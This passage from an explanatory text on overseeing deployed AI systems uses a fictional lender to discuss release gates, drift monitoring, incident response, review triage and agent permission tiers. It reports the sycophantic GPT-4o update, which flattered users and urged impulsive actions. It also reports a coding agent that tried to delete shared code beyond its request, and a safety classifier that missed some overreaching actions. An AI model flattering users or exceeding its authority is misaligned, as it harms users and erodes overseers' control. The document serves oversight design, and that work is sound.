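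Suppose the lender's agent enters a wrong income after reading a blurred payslip. The investigator reruns the task 20 times with the blurred copy and 20 times with a clear one. The agent gets the income right six times with the blurred copy and 18 times with the clear one. This is good evidence that blurred payslips cause errors, but it doesn't prove that the blur caused this particular error, since the agent also made two mistakes with the clear copy.

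Such tests require an accurate copy of the original situation, which is hard to make. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored saved states with matching hashes in a system where tools sometimes failed at random. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases with a 5 per cent failure rate, and in 20 of 24 with a 20 per cent rate. A matching hash shows only that the saved state has not changed, and this saved state left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, the differences disappeared. Comparing the restored copies with one another would not have revealed the fault, because they had always agreed.

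Many failures may have no single decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif could confirm such a step by replay in only 66 of 596 failures, because most of the agents had left the task unfinished without doing anything that made success impossible.

Investigators can agree on every event and still disagree about which one to blame. If one agent misreads a payslip at step 3 and a second agent, assigned to check the figure, accepts it at step 9, step 3 is to blame under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues would blame step 9, because the mistake could still be corrected until the checker missed it. The lender could usefully fix both steps, but if it also wants to hold someone responsible, it has to decide beforehand what each person and check is supposed to catch.

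## Release gates, change control, monitoring and incident response

A release gate is a check that a model or change must pass before it goes into use. The lender's gate had one criterion, that at least 95 per cent of recommendations were correct, and the new income rule met it. After the carpenter's complaint, the lender could add a second criterion, that the system must be correct for at least 85 per cent of self-employed applicants. The income rule would have failed this one, because the system was correct for only 77 per cent of them at the time.

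### Setting the criteria before the test

The lender must choose both figures before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team whose model scores 94.6 per cent just before launch can find reasons to accept 94.5 as the pass mark. The lender should also limit how many times a team may try. Under the stricter rule of 962 correct answers out of 1,000, a model that is not good enough has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the team tests five such models, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes can be nearly 23 per cent.

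Small groups need more test cases. If the test includes 100 self-employed applicants, a model that is right for 80 per cent of such people will still score at least 85 per cent about one time in eight. With 400, it will do so less than one time in 100.

Sometimes the lender will have a good reason to release a model that has failed a release criterion, such as when the current model is worse. The release then needs a waiver from someone other than the person who wants it. The head of credit risk approves the lender's releases, so the chief risk officer might grant the waivers. The lender can rule out waivers for some criteria, such as having a tested rollback. It should also count the waivers it grants. If 20 of 52 releases in a year needed one, either the criteria are wrong or people aren't taking them seriously.

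### Rules that software can enforce

With policy as code, the lender writes its criteria as rules that a program applies to every release. When an engineer asks to release a change, the release software collects the test results, the approval and the plan for undoing the change, and sends them to a policy engine. Nirujan and colleagues give Open Policy Agent as an example. If the engine rejects the release, the software does not copy the change to the live servers.

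The engine can give the same three answers as the system that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built for agents: allow, refuse or send to a person. A refusal overrides the other two, and any request that no rule covers goes to a person. The lender's rules might look like this:

| What the engine finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 95 per cent right overall, or fewer than 85 per cent of the self-employed | Refuse |
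| No tested plan for restoring the old version | Refuse |
| The engineer who made the change also approved it | Refuse |
| A tester has recorded an objection | Send to the chief risk officer |
| A type of change that the rules do not mention | Send to the head of credit risk |
| None of these, and the head of credit risk has approved | Allow |

The engine would have blocked the income rule because of the first line, even with approval from the head of credit risk. If the chief risk officer grants a waiver, the rules need an explicit exception for it, with an end date. Each rule also requires a particular kind of evidence, so additional test reports cannot make up for a missing restoration plan.

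Rules can be wrong too. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest running a new rule in shadow mode first, recording what it would have decided without enforcing it. The lender could apply a proposed rule to last year's 52 releases and look at each one whose result would change.

A policy engine is useless if engineers can reach the servers by another route. Even if they can't, the engine can confirm only that an approval exists, not that the approver thought about it. Somebody still has to decide whether 85 per cent is good enough, whether last year's applicants resemble next year's, and whether the reason for a waiver is good. Fixed rules also tend to be cautious. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared rule-based engines and a language model with human judgment on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation. Two people judged the cases independently and agreed every time. The rule-based engines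 were more conservative than these two, and the language model came closer to their answers. The lender may still prefer the rules, because it can predict and replay their decisions.

### Releasing in stages

A change that passes the gate should reach a few customers before it reaches all of them. The lender might use the new version for a random 10 per cent of applications in the first week, or 100 a day. The four reviewers could check all 100 and still have time to review 44 of the other 900.

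If the lender had released the income rule this way, about 70 of the week's 700 staged applications would have come from self-employed people, and about 16 of those would have had a wrong recommendation, compared with about 19 of the 630 from employees. If the reviewers recorded their corrections by group, they would almost certainly have noticed the difference in error rates. The drawback is that the other 6,300 applications get much less checking than usual that week.

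The lender also needs to be able to roll back a release, which means restoring every part of the system that changed. Reloading last month's model would not have helped the carpenter, because the faulty rule was in separate code. A rollback should also require less approval than a release. An engineer on duty at two in the morning should be able to restore a version that the head of credit risk has already approved without having to reach her first.

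### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Release stages and gates catch a problem only if someone is measuring it. OpenAI learned this when an update made GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the update passed through the company's release process.

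The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that ratings in particular can favour agreeable answers.

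Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills, such as mathematics and coding, and of its chat performance and personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experts also spent time talking to the model, and an A/B test compared it with the existing version on a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

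Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a subjective impression. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI describes the launch as the company's decision and names no person or team.

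The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter statement that OpenAI published first.

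OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a launch as safety problems do, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test results are good. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced this update in advance, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and describe their known limitations.

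The A/B test was a kind of staged release, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery, so a longer test with the same measure might have made OpenAI more confident in the update. The full rollout took about a day, so most of the monitoring happened after everyone had the update.

It is harder to judge how much weight a tester's unease deserves, because OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. A company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. Under the lender's rules, any recorded objection goes to the chief risk officer, who must answer it in writing before the release goes ahead. That wouldn't guarantee a better decision, but it would record who made it and why.

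### Which changes reopen approval

OpenAI concluded that no launch is really small, but a company that ran its full process for every change would have little time for anything else. It therefore needs a way to tell which changes require a new approval. Medical regulation has the most developed rules for this. Makers of medical devices must generally go back to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for makers who want to retrain a model regularly.

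A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for such changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each one and what criteria each must meet, and assesses the benefits and risks. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The current version, from August 2025, has the same three parts.

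The 2024 text illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices. One is a hospital monitor that warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker has a plan to retrain the model so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the retrained model meets the plan's criteria, the maker can release it without a new submission. In another version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker may not advertise this without a new submission, however good the prediction is, because the plan did not cover it.

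Another hypothetical device analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its manufacturer may extend the software to new smartphones whose cameras meet the specification in the plan, but needs a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera or to offer the software directly to patients. Even a planned change will probably need a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the agreed test method, and selling the altered device without one can lead to seizure or a court order.

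Manufacturers cannot avoid these requirements by rewriting the plan, because changes to the plan generally need approval too. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum took the same position in August 2026, but Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that some countries may allow minor revisions.

Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 (5.4 per cent) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) adds that 72 per cent of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts and a way of notifying users. The final guidance came out only in December 2024, which may explain some of the low take-up, but the researchers suspect that there are other, unidentified barriers.

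At least one company has carried out such an update and published the result. It updated Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used to train it. The developers also had to show that it was no worse than the old version for subgroups.

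The EU AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, so a provider could try to cover almost any change with a vague definition.

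The lender can use the same idea without a regulator. It should sort changes by their effect on recommendations, because the engineer who altered the income rule thought the change was minor. A simple test is to run 1,000 past applications through the old and new versions and count the recommendations that differ. For example, the test might show that the new income rule changes 11 recommendations, all for self-employed people.

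| Change | What the lender's plan requires |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model on newer data with the same fields | The normal release gate |
| Change how the system reads a field | The comparison on 1,000 past applications, and full approval if more than five recommendations differ |
| Move the cut-off | A new test for each group, and full approval |
| Use the score to set interest rates | A new risk assessment, as for a new system |

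### Measuring drift

Change control does not help when the applicants change and the system stays the same. Because repayment figures arrive so late, the lender watches the applications and the scores instead. Banks commonly do this with the population stability index, or PSI. They divide the scores into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band now with the share when they built the model:

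PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) ln(a_i / e_i)

Here e_i is the expected share in band i, a_i is the actual share, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender chose four bands that each held a quarter of applicants, and this month the lowest band holds 10 per cent and the highest holds 40 per cent.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | a_i − e_i | ln(a_i / e_i) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
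| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.208 |

The index is about 0.21. By custom, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a higher value may mean the bank should rebuild the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis and calls them arbitrary, because Lewis did not connect them to any particular size of change or allow for chance.

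How far the index moves by chance depends on the number of applicants and bands. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of applicants approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. With four bands and 1,000 applicants, the index would exceed 0.008 by chance only about one time in 20. With 50 applicants, it would exceed about 0.16 equally often, and that value is in the range that calls for an investigation. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites two earlier studies that objected to the fixed cut-offs for this reason.

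Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten bands from an unchanged population, and the index still exceeded 0.25 in 24 per cent of them. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) monitored drift-free data for 30 simulated days, using ten bands and a cut-off of 0.2. With 50 records a day there was an alarm every day, with 200 there were alarms on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more there were none.

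Potgieter and colleagues also object that the index misses real changes in large samples. With 500 borrowers and a true shift of 0.1, it almost never reached 0.25. This objection is less serious, because an index that correctly measures a shift of 0.1 should come out near 0.1. The bank has missed something only if a shift of that size matters. Potgieter and colleagues would have the bank first decide how large a change matters, for example by tolerating up to five percentage points in any band, and then test whether the actual change is larger. Switching to another index would achieve less. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) found that the differences between the PSI and two related measures disappear in large samples.

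### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

The lender's scores have clearly moved, since an index of 0.21 is far more than chance would produce with 1,000 applicants. But the same index could result from a harmless change or a serious fault. An advertising campaign might have attracted people with higher incomes, whom the model assesses well, or a fault might be doubling some of the recorded incomes, so that the lender approves loans people cannot repay.

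In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied the ambiguity between a real change in behaviour and a data fault, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Customers may be listening less, or a failed link between two tables may have replaced their listening figures with zeros. The data look similar in both cases, but retraining may help in the first, while in the second someone must repair the link.

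Leest and colleagues tried two methods of estimating the model's accuracy without knowing who had left. The first, which assumes that the customers have changed, was off by an average of 0.01 when they had, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.16 when there was a data fault instead. The second, which assumes a data fault, was off by 0.05 when there was one and by 0.41 when the customers had changed. When both had happened, the errors were 0.11 and 0.36, respectively. Assuming that the model was as accurate as before would have been off by only 0.06. The lender should therefore rule out a data fault, perhaps by comparing recorded incomes with tax returns, before it trusts such an estimate or retrains the model.

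Some drift is harmless. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of an input that is pure random noise, whose values can shift without making the model less accurate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test meant to flag only harmful changes. It compares the model's current error rate with the rate under normal conditions and raises an alarm only if the increase is excessive.

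The opposite case, harm with hardly any drift, is more worrying. Suppose that each day the income rule moved 20 of the 100 self-employed applicants from the second score band to the lowest. Among all 1,000 applicants, the lowest band would then hold 27 per cent and the second 23 per cent, instead of 25 each, and the index would be 0.003. Among the self-employed, the lowest band would hold 45 per cent and the second 5 per cent, and the index would be 0.44. A lender that calculated only the overall index would have seen nothing wrong, even though the carpenter had lost her loan.

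### An error budget for decisions

Scores are only indirect evidence, so the lender also needs to check some decisions. Suppose an experienced reviewer re-examines 20 random decisions a day, or 600 in 30 days. The model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so perhaps 30 of these will be bad decisions, an error rate the lender knew about when it approved the model. The lender wants to find faults that its own changes introduce, so it counts a reversal only when the reviewer traces the mistake to wrong data or a software fault, and sets a limit of 2 per cent for these reversals.

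The limit allows 12 reversals in 600 decisions, which is the lender's error budget for the month. By day 10 the reviewer has found nine, which is three-quarters of the budget in a third of the month. At this rate, the total would reach 27 by the end of the month. The lender now follows a rule it wrote beforehand and stops all releases except repairs and rollbacks until someone finds the cause.

Nine reversals in 200 decisions could happen by chance. If the true rate were 2 per cent, the lender would find nine or more about one time in 50. Checking the count every day makes a false alarm more likely, but a few unnecessary freezes do less harm than another problem like the income rule.

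The main benefit is that nobody has to win an argument on day 10. Engineers who want to release quickly have a reason to release carefully, because faults use up an allowance they share. But the budget treats all reversals alike. About 60 of the 600 decisions concern self-employed people, and if all 12 permitted reversals were among them, one in five would have received a faulty decision while the lender stayed within its limit. The lender should set a separate limit for this group. The reviewer also should not report to anyone who is waiting for a release, since the easiest way to stay within the budget is to reverse fewer decisions.

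### Responding to an incident

The lender's income rule harmed people for nine weeks because nobody was responsible for noticing the problem. A written trigger would help. For example, the lender might open an incident whenever reviewers make five similar corrections in a week, or whenever two customers complain of the same fault. Whoever is on duty would then check the list of recent changes for a possible cause. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers did not at first connect the problems reported to them with a recent change.

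The next task is to contain the harm, even if no one fully understands it yet. OpenAI did this by changing the system prompt on Sunday night and leaving the slower rollback for Monday. If the lender switched its model off, its four reviewers could not keep up, and 856 people would join the queue every day. If the fault affects only the self-employed, the lender can hold their 100 applications for review and let the rest continue. Alenezi recommends having a fallback, such as a simpler model or a set of fixed rules, ready for when a model's outputs fail their checks. The person on duty needs the authority to use these measures without asking first.

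Containment protects future applicants, but the lender still has to find the people it has already harmed. At 11 a day, the income rule changes 693 recommendations in 63 days. Software can identify these by rerunning the 63,000 applications under the old rule, and the four reviewers would then need nearly five days to check the 693 cases. The lender should write to these applicants at once, without waiting for the reviewers to finish, because someone who needed the money may be about to borrow it elsewhere at a higher rate. The procedure should also specify which authorities to inform, by when, and who is responsible for doing so, so that staff don't have to look up legal deadlines during an incident.

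Once the system is stable, the lender reviews what happened, focusing on why each control missed the fault. The gate and the drift index both used an overall average. The reviewers saw a few odd files each and had nowhere to report a pattern. Each finding should lead to a repair with an owner and a due date. OpenAI's review, for example, led to new tests for sycophancy.

### Testing the response

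An organisation can test its procedures by rehearsing them. In a copy of its system, the lender could switch the income rule back to the latest month without telling the staff on duty, feed in realistic applications, and time the staff's response. The results below are invented.

| Step | First exercise | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | 26 hours | 5 hours |
| Decide to go back | 3 hours | 20 minutes |
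| Restore the old version on every server | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Applications processed before the fault ended | About 1,240 | 250 |

In the first exercise, restoring the old version was the shortest of the three steps, at 50 minutes. If the lender had spent three months shortening that step, it would have protected fewer than 35 applicants. It protected more by calculating the drift index for each group and by appointing a deputy for the only person who could order a rollback, who had been on a plane. Timing should therefore start when the fault begins. The tester should also check that staff restored everything, because restoring the old model but leaving the new income code in place would look like a successful rollback.

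The lender should also count repeat failures. Suppose it has 12 incidents in a year, and three have a cause that it was supposed to have fixed after an earlier review. Twelve incidents are too few to show a meaningful trend, but each of the three is direct evidence that a repair did not work. The lender can catch some failed repairs sooner by putting old faults back into the test system and checking that the release gate now blocks them.

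Exercises that start with a clear alarm are the easiest to run but the least like real incidents. At least one exercise a year should start with only a reviewer's remark that the self-employed files look odd this week. OpenAI had about that much warning from its testers before the launch.

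## Choosing which decisions people review

Even with good release gates and monitoring, the lender's model makes about 50 wrong recommendations a day. The lender's four reviewers can look carefully at only 144 of the 1,000 daily recommendations, so someone has to decide which ones they review, and whether they do so before or after the recommendation takes effect.

### Before, afterwards or on request

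If a person must approve an action before it happens, a good reviewer can prevent the harm completely. This suits actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo, such as paying out a large loan to someone who cannot repay it. However, it delays every case, including the great majority that were fine. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compares designs for several industries and finds that the design depends a lot on the time available. An assistant that assesses loans to small businesses has four hours per application, so a credit officer can make every final decision. An agent that handles alerts in a telephone network has five minutes, so it deals with minor alerts itself and passes only serious ones to a person.

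People can review an action afterwards if it is easy to reverse. The lender could send out a decline at once and have a reviewer check it that evening. If the applicant learns the next morning that she has the loan after all, she has lost only a day, but the harm grows with time, so later review needs a deadline. A mistaken approval is harder to reverse because the lender has to get its money back from the borrower. The lender should therefore review doubtful approvals before it pays and doubtful declines soon after it sends them.

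A lender that receives 1,000 applications a day cannot have people review every one. An escalation trigger selects cases for review when they meet a condition, such as a mismatch between the recorded income and the tax return. Triggers suit fast systems with many cases if errors leave a visible sign, but they miss kinds of error that nobody foresaw.

Random sampling prevents little harm directly. If reviewers check 20 of every 1,000 decisions, they have a 2 per cent chance of seeing any particular error. But they can use the sample to estimate how often the system is wrong, and they can find faults that no review trigger covers. Random sampling is enough on its own only where a single error does limited damage.

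Finally, the affected person can appeal, which works best for errors she can recognise, such as a wrong income figure. But appeals come after the decision, and they depend on people knowing what went wrong and having the energy to object. Some uses of AI have no obvious person to appeal. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that the EU AI Act's right to an explanation applies to specified decisions, whereas public bodies also use AI to classify and summarise evidence. If a tool files complaints about damp housing under the wrong heading, officials may underestimate the problem, but nobody receives a decision they can contest.

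### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing if it avoids more loss, on average, than it costs. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, q the catch rate, L the loss avoided when a reviewer corrects an error, and c the cost of the review. The review helps only if the recommendation is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability p × q. The average saving is therefore pqL, and the lender should send a case to a reviewer if

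p q L > c

Suppose that reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors they see, that correcting an error avoids a loss of $2,000, and that a review takes ten minutes and costs $10 in staff time. A review then pays for itself if p, the chance that the recommendation is wrong, is above 10 / (0.7 × 2,000), or about 0.7 per cent. For the average application, p is 5 per cent, so a review avoids an expected loss of $70. Most applications would probably justify a review, but the lender has too few reviewers to check them all. On these figures, it should hire more. A fifth reviewer who checked 36 random applications a day would avoid about $2,520 in losses and cost $360.

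The break-even value of p is sensitive to the assumptions. If reviewers also overturned 1 per cent of correct recommendations, at a loss of $2,000 each time, it would rise to about 2.1 per cent. If a reviewer sees an approval only after the lender has paid out, and can save just $200 of the $2,000, p must be above 7 per cent for review to be worthwhile.

When there are too few reviewers to check every application that passes this test, the lender should rank applications by the average saving, pqL, and review those with the largest savings first. An application with a 4 per cent chance of error and $10,000 at stake comes before one with a 15 per cent chance and $2,000 at stake, because reviewing the first saves $280 on average and reviewing the second saves $210. If some reviews take longer than others, the lender should rank by the average saving per minute of review.

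### Three policies for the same four reviewers

The lender has 24 hours of reviewer time a day. The table compares three ways to use it. The catch rates and the number of errors among the riskiest applications are assumptions.

| Policy | Applications reviewed | Errors among them | Catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything hastily | 1,000 | 50 | 20 per cent | 10 |
| Review a random sample carefully | 144 | About 7 | 70 per cent | About 5 |
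| Review the riskiest carefully | 144 | 30 | 70 per cent | 21 |

Hasty review, at 86 seconds per application, finds twice as many errors as careful review of a random sample. It would find more at any catch rate above about 10 per cent. Managers who require careful review but choose the files at random therefore waste much of the reviewers' effort.

Reviewing the riskiest applications works best, and the ranking doesn't have to be very accurate. If the top 144 contained only 15 errors, about one file in ten, the reviewers would still catch slightly more than they would by rushing through everything. But this policy leaves 20 errors a day among the 856 applications that nobody opens. If one group's applications are wrongly ranked as low risk, most of those errors could fall on that group.

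### When the risk score is poor

The lender might rank applications by how close their scores are to the cut-off, since a small change in those cases would reverse the recommendation. This ranking would probably not have selected the carpenter's application for review. With less than half her income on record, her score may well have been far below the cut-off, and her application would have looked like a clear case. Nobody could have told from the score that the model's input was wrong. If the ranking is no better than chance at finding errors, careful review of 144 applications catches about five errors a day instead of 21.

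Even a score that works in one version of a system may fail in the next. Yorke used eight configurations of the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels from human coders. The configurations differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. But when Yorke applied one hypothetical rule to all eight, flagging every answer with a score below 0.99 for human review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent. At the lender, that would mean anywhere from 9 to 410 reviews a day.

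The rule was useful in the default configuration, where it flagged 36.0 per cent of answers. Of the unflagged answers, 83.6 per cent were correct, compared with 69.6 per cent of all answers. When the model was prompted to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9 per cent of answers, and 68.7 per cent of the unflagged answers were correct, compared with 68.5 per cent of all answers. Nearly every score was then close to 1, even when the answer disagreed with the human coders.

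The way the software extracted the scores may explain part of this. It took the probability at one position in the model's output, which could come before the final answer if the model reasoned first, so the result is not evidence that reasoning makes models overconfident. The study covers one model and one task, and no reviewers took part, so it cannot show how many errors people would have caught. It does show that rewriting a prompt can change which cases people see while the written policy and the overall accuracy stay much the same. The lender should treat such an edit as a change to its review procedure and test it as one.

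Another common idea is to run several models and have people review only the cases where the models disagree. In Yorke's data, all eight configurations gave the same topic for 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, so people would not have reviewed those 908. For 191 of them, or 21 per cent, the shared answer differed from the human label. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but configurations of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

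The lender can keep the workload steady by reviewing a fixed number of cases from the top of the ranking instead of every case above a fixed threshold. It should also reserve some reviews for other cases. If 15 go to applicants who ask for a review and 20 to a random sample, 109 remain for the riskiest applications. Over a month, reviewers should find errors several times as often among the riskiest applications as in the random sample. If the two rates are similar, the ranking is no longer identifying the applications where errors are most likely.

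### Permission tiers for agents

Agents make the shortage of reviewers much worse. At 40 steps per application, the lender's agent would take 40,000 steps a day. Huang and Zhou recommend sorting an agent's actions by whether people can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software then blocks each action, allows it or sends it to a person, as the policy engine does with releases. If the categories are too broad, the software blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, they take a lot of work to maintain.

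Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system of this kind for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files within the project, because developers can inspect and undo those edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to a classifier, a separate use of a language model that decides whether to allow them. In one incident the company logged, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete copies of the code on a shared server. The classifier is meant to block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. A blocked agent looks for a safer route, and after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to the user.

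The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic advised against using the classifier in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

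The lender's tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Read a payslip | Random sample of the logs |
| Allow, but make it easy to undo | Add a note to an applicant's file | Afterwards, within a day |
| Ask first | Correct a recorded income | A reviewer compares the figure with the tax return |
| Forbid | Change the cut-off | None, because the agent may never do this |

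Third-tier requests go to the same reviewers as everything else. If the agent asks to correct 60 incomes a day and each takes three minutes to check, the checks take three hours, which is enough time for 18 full reviews. If the reviewers approve the corrections without checking them, the tier provides no real review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy in practice than the policy states.

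### How often users approve and interrupt

Records from Claude Code suggest that people approve many requests with little scrutiny. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. In a test by the company, people caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, so the high approval rate may not be due only to most requests being safe. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may scrutinise plans more because a plan covers a whole task and comes up less often than a command. The lender could have a reviewer approve the agent's plan for an unusual application instead of each step.

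Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action first. This is plausible, but interruptions might also rise because unapproved actions go wrong more often, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

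Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise actions that people can undo. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and judged only 0.8 per cent to be irreversible, though it could not see everything the customers' systems did. If the same share applied to the lender's agent, 320 of its 40,000 daily steps would need approval beforehand, more than twice as many as four reviewers could examine at ten minutes per step. People were also involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on the most complex.

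Data from outside Anthropic show that users do much of their correcting after the agent has finished. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how they were using it, but pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, mostly to correct the agent once it had finished. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found the reverse, so the lender shouldn't count on an agent to recognise when it needs help.

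Developers who carefully review a coding agent's finished code do not necessarily review its actions carefully before approving them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review cannot make up for careless approval, because some actions leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent can read a file of passwords, send it elsewhere and still produce a good program.

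The survey also suggests that an organisation should set its own permission tiers. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the type of work accounted for only 2.1 per cent. However, 65 per cent of the developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, so many of them might welcome a common rule. The developers were volunteers reporting their own habits, and Wu and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample.

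Interviews better show why people check the way they do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before starting an agent, planned the work with it, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched it in real time, partly because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. This may have changed as agents have taken on longer work.

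Reviewing the results was hard because the developers had not written the code, and they felt they had to reread all of it each time the agent fixed something. They saved time by skimming, assuming the agent had followed its plan, and treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject. One compared two agents' answers and felt more confident when they matched, a shortcut that would have missed 191 questions in Yorke's data. Dhanorkar and colleagues see such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. A manager at the lender who sends reviewers more cases without giving them more time should expect them to take similar shortcuts.

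### When more review catches less

The rule pqL > c treats the catch rate as fixed, but the catch rate may fall as cases accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the consequences using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score, and software sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer and allowed the rest.

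The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, for example, the chance is 50 per cent at the 50th review and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when escalating everything |
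|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 per cent | 56 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 25 | 64 per cent | 42 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 50 | 72 per cent | 22 per cent | 39 per cent |

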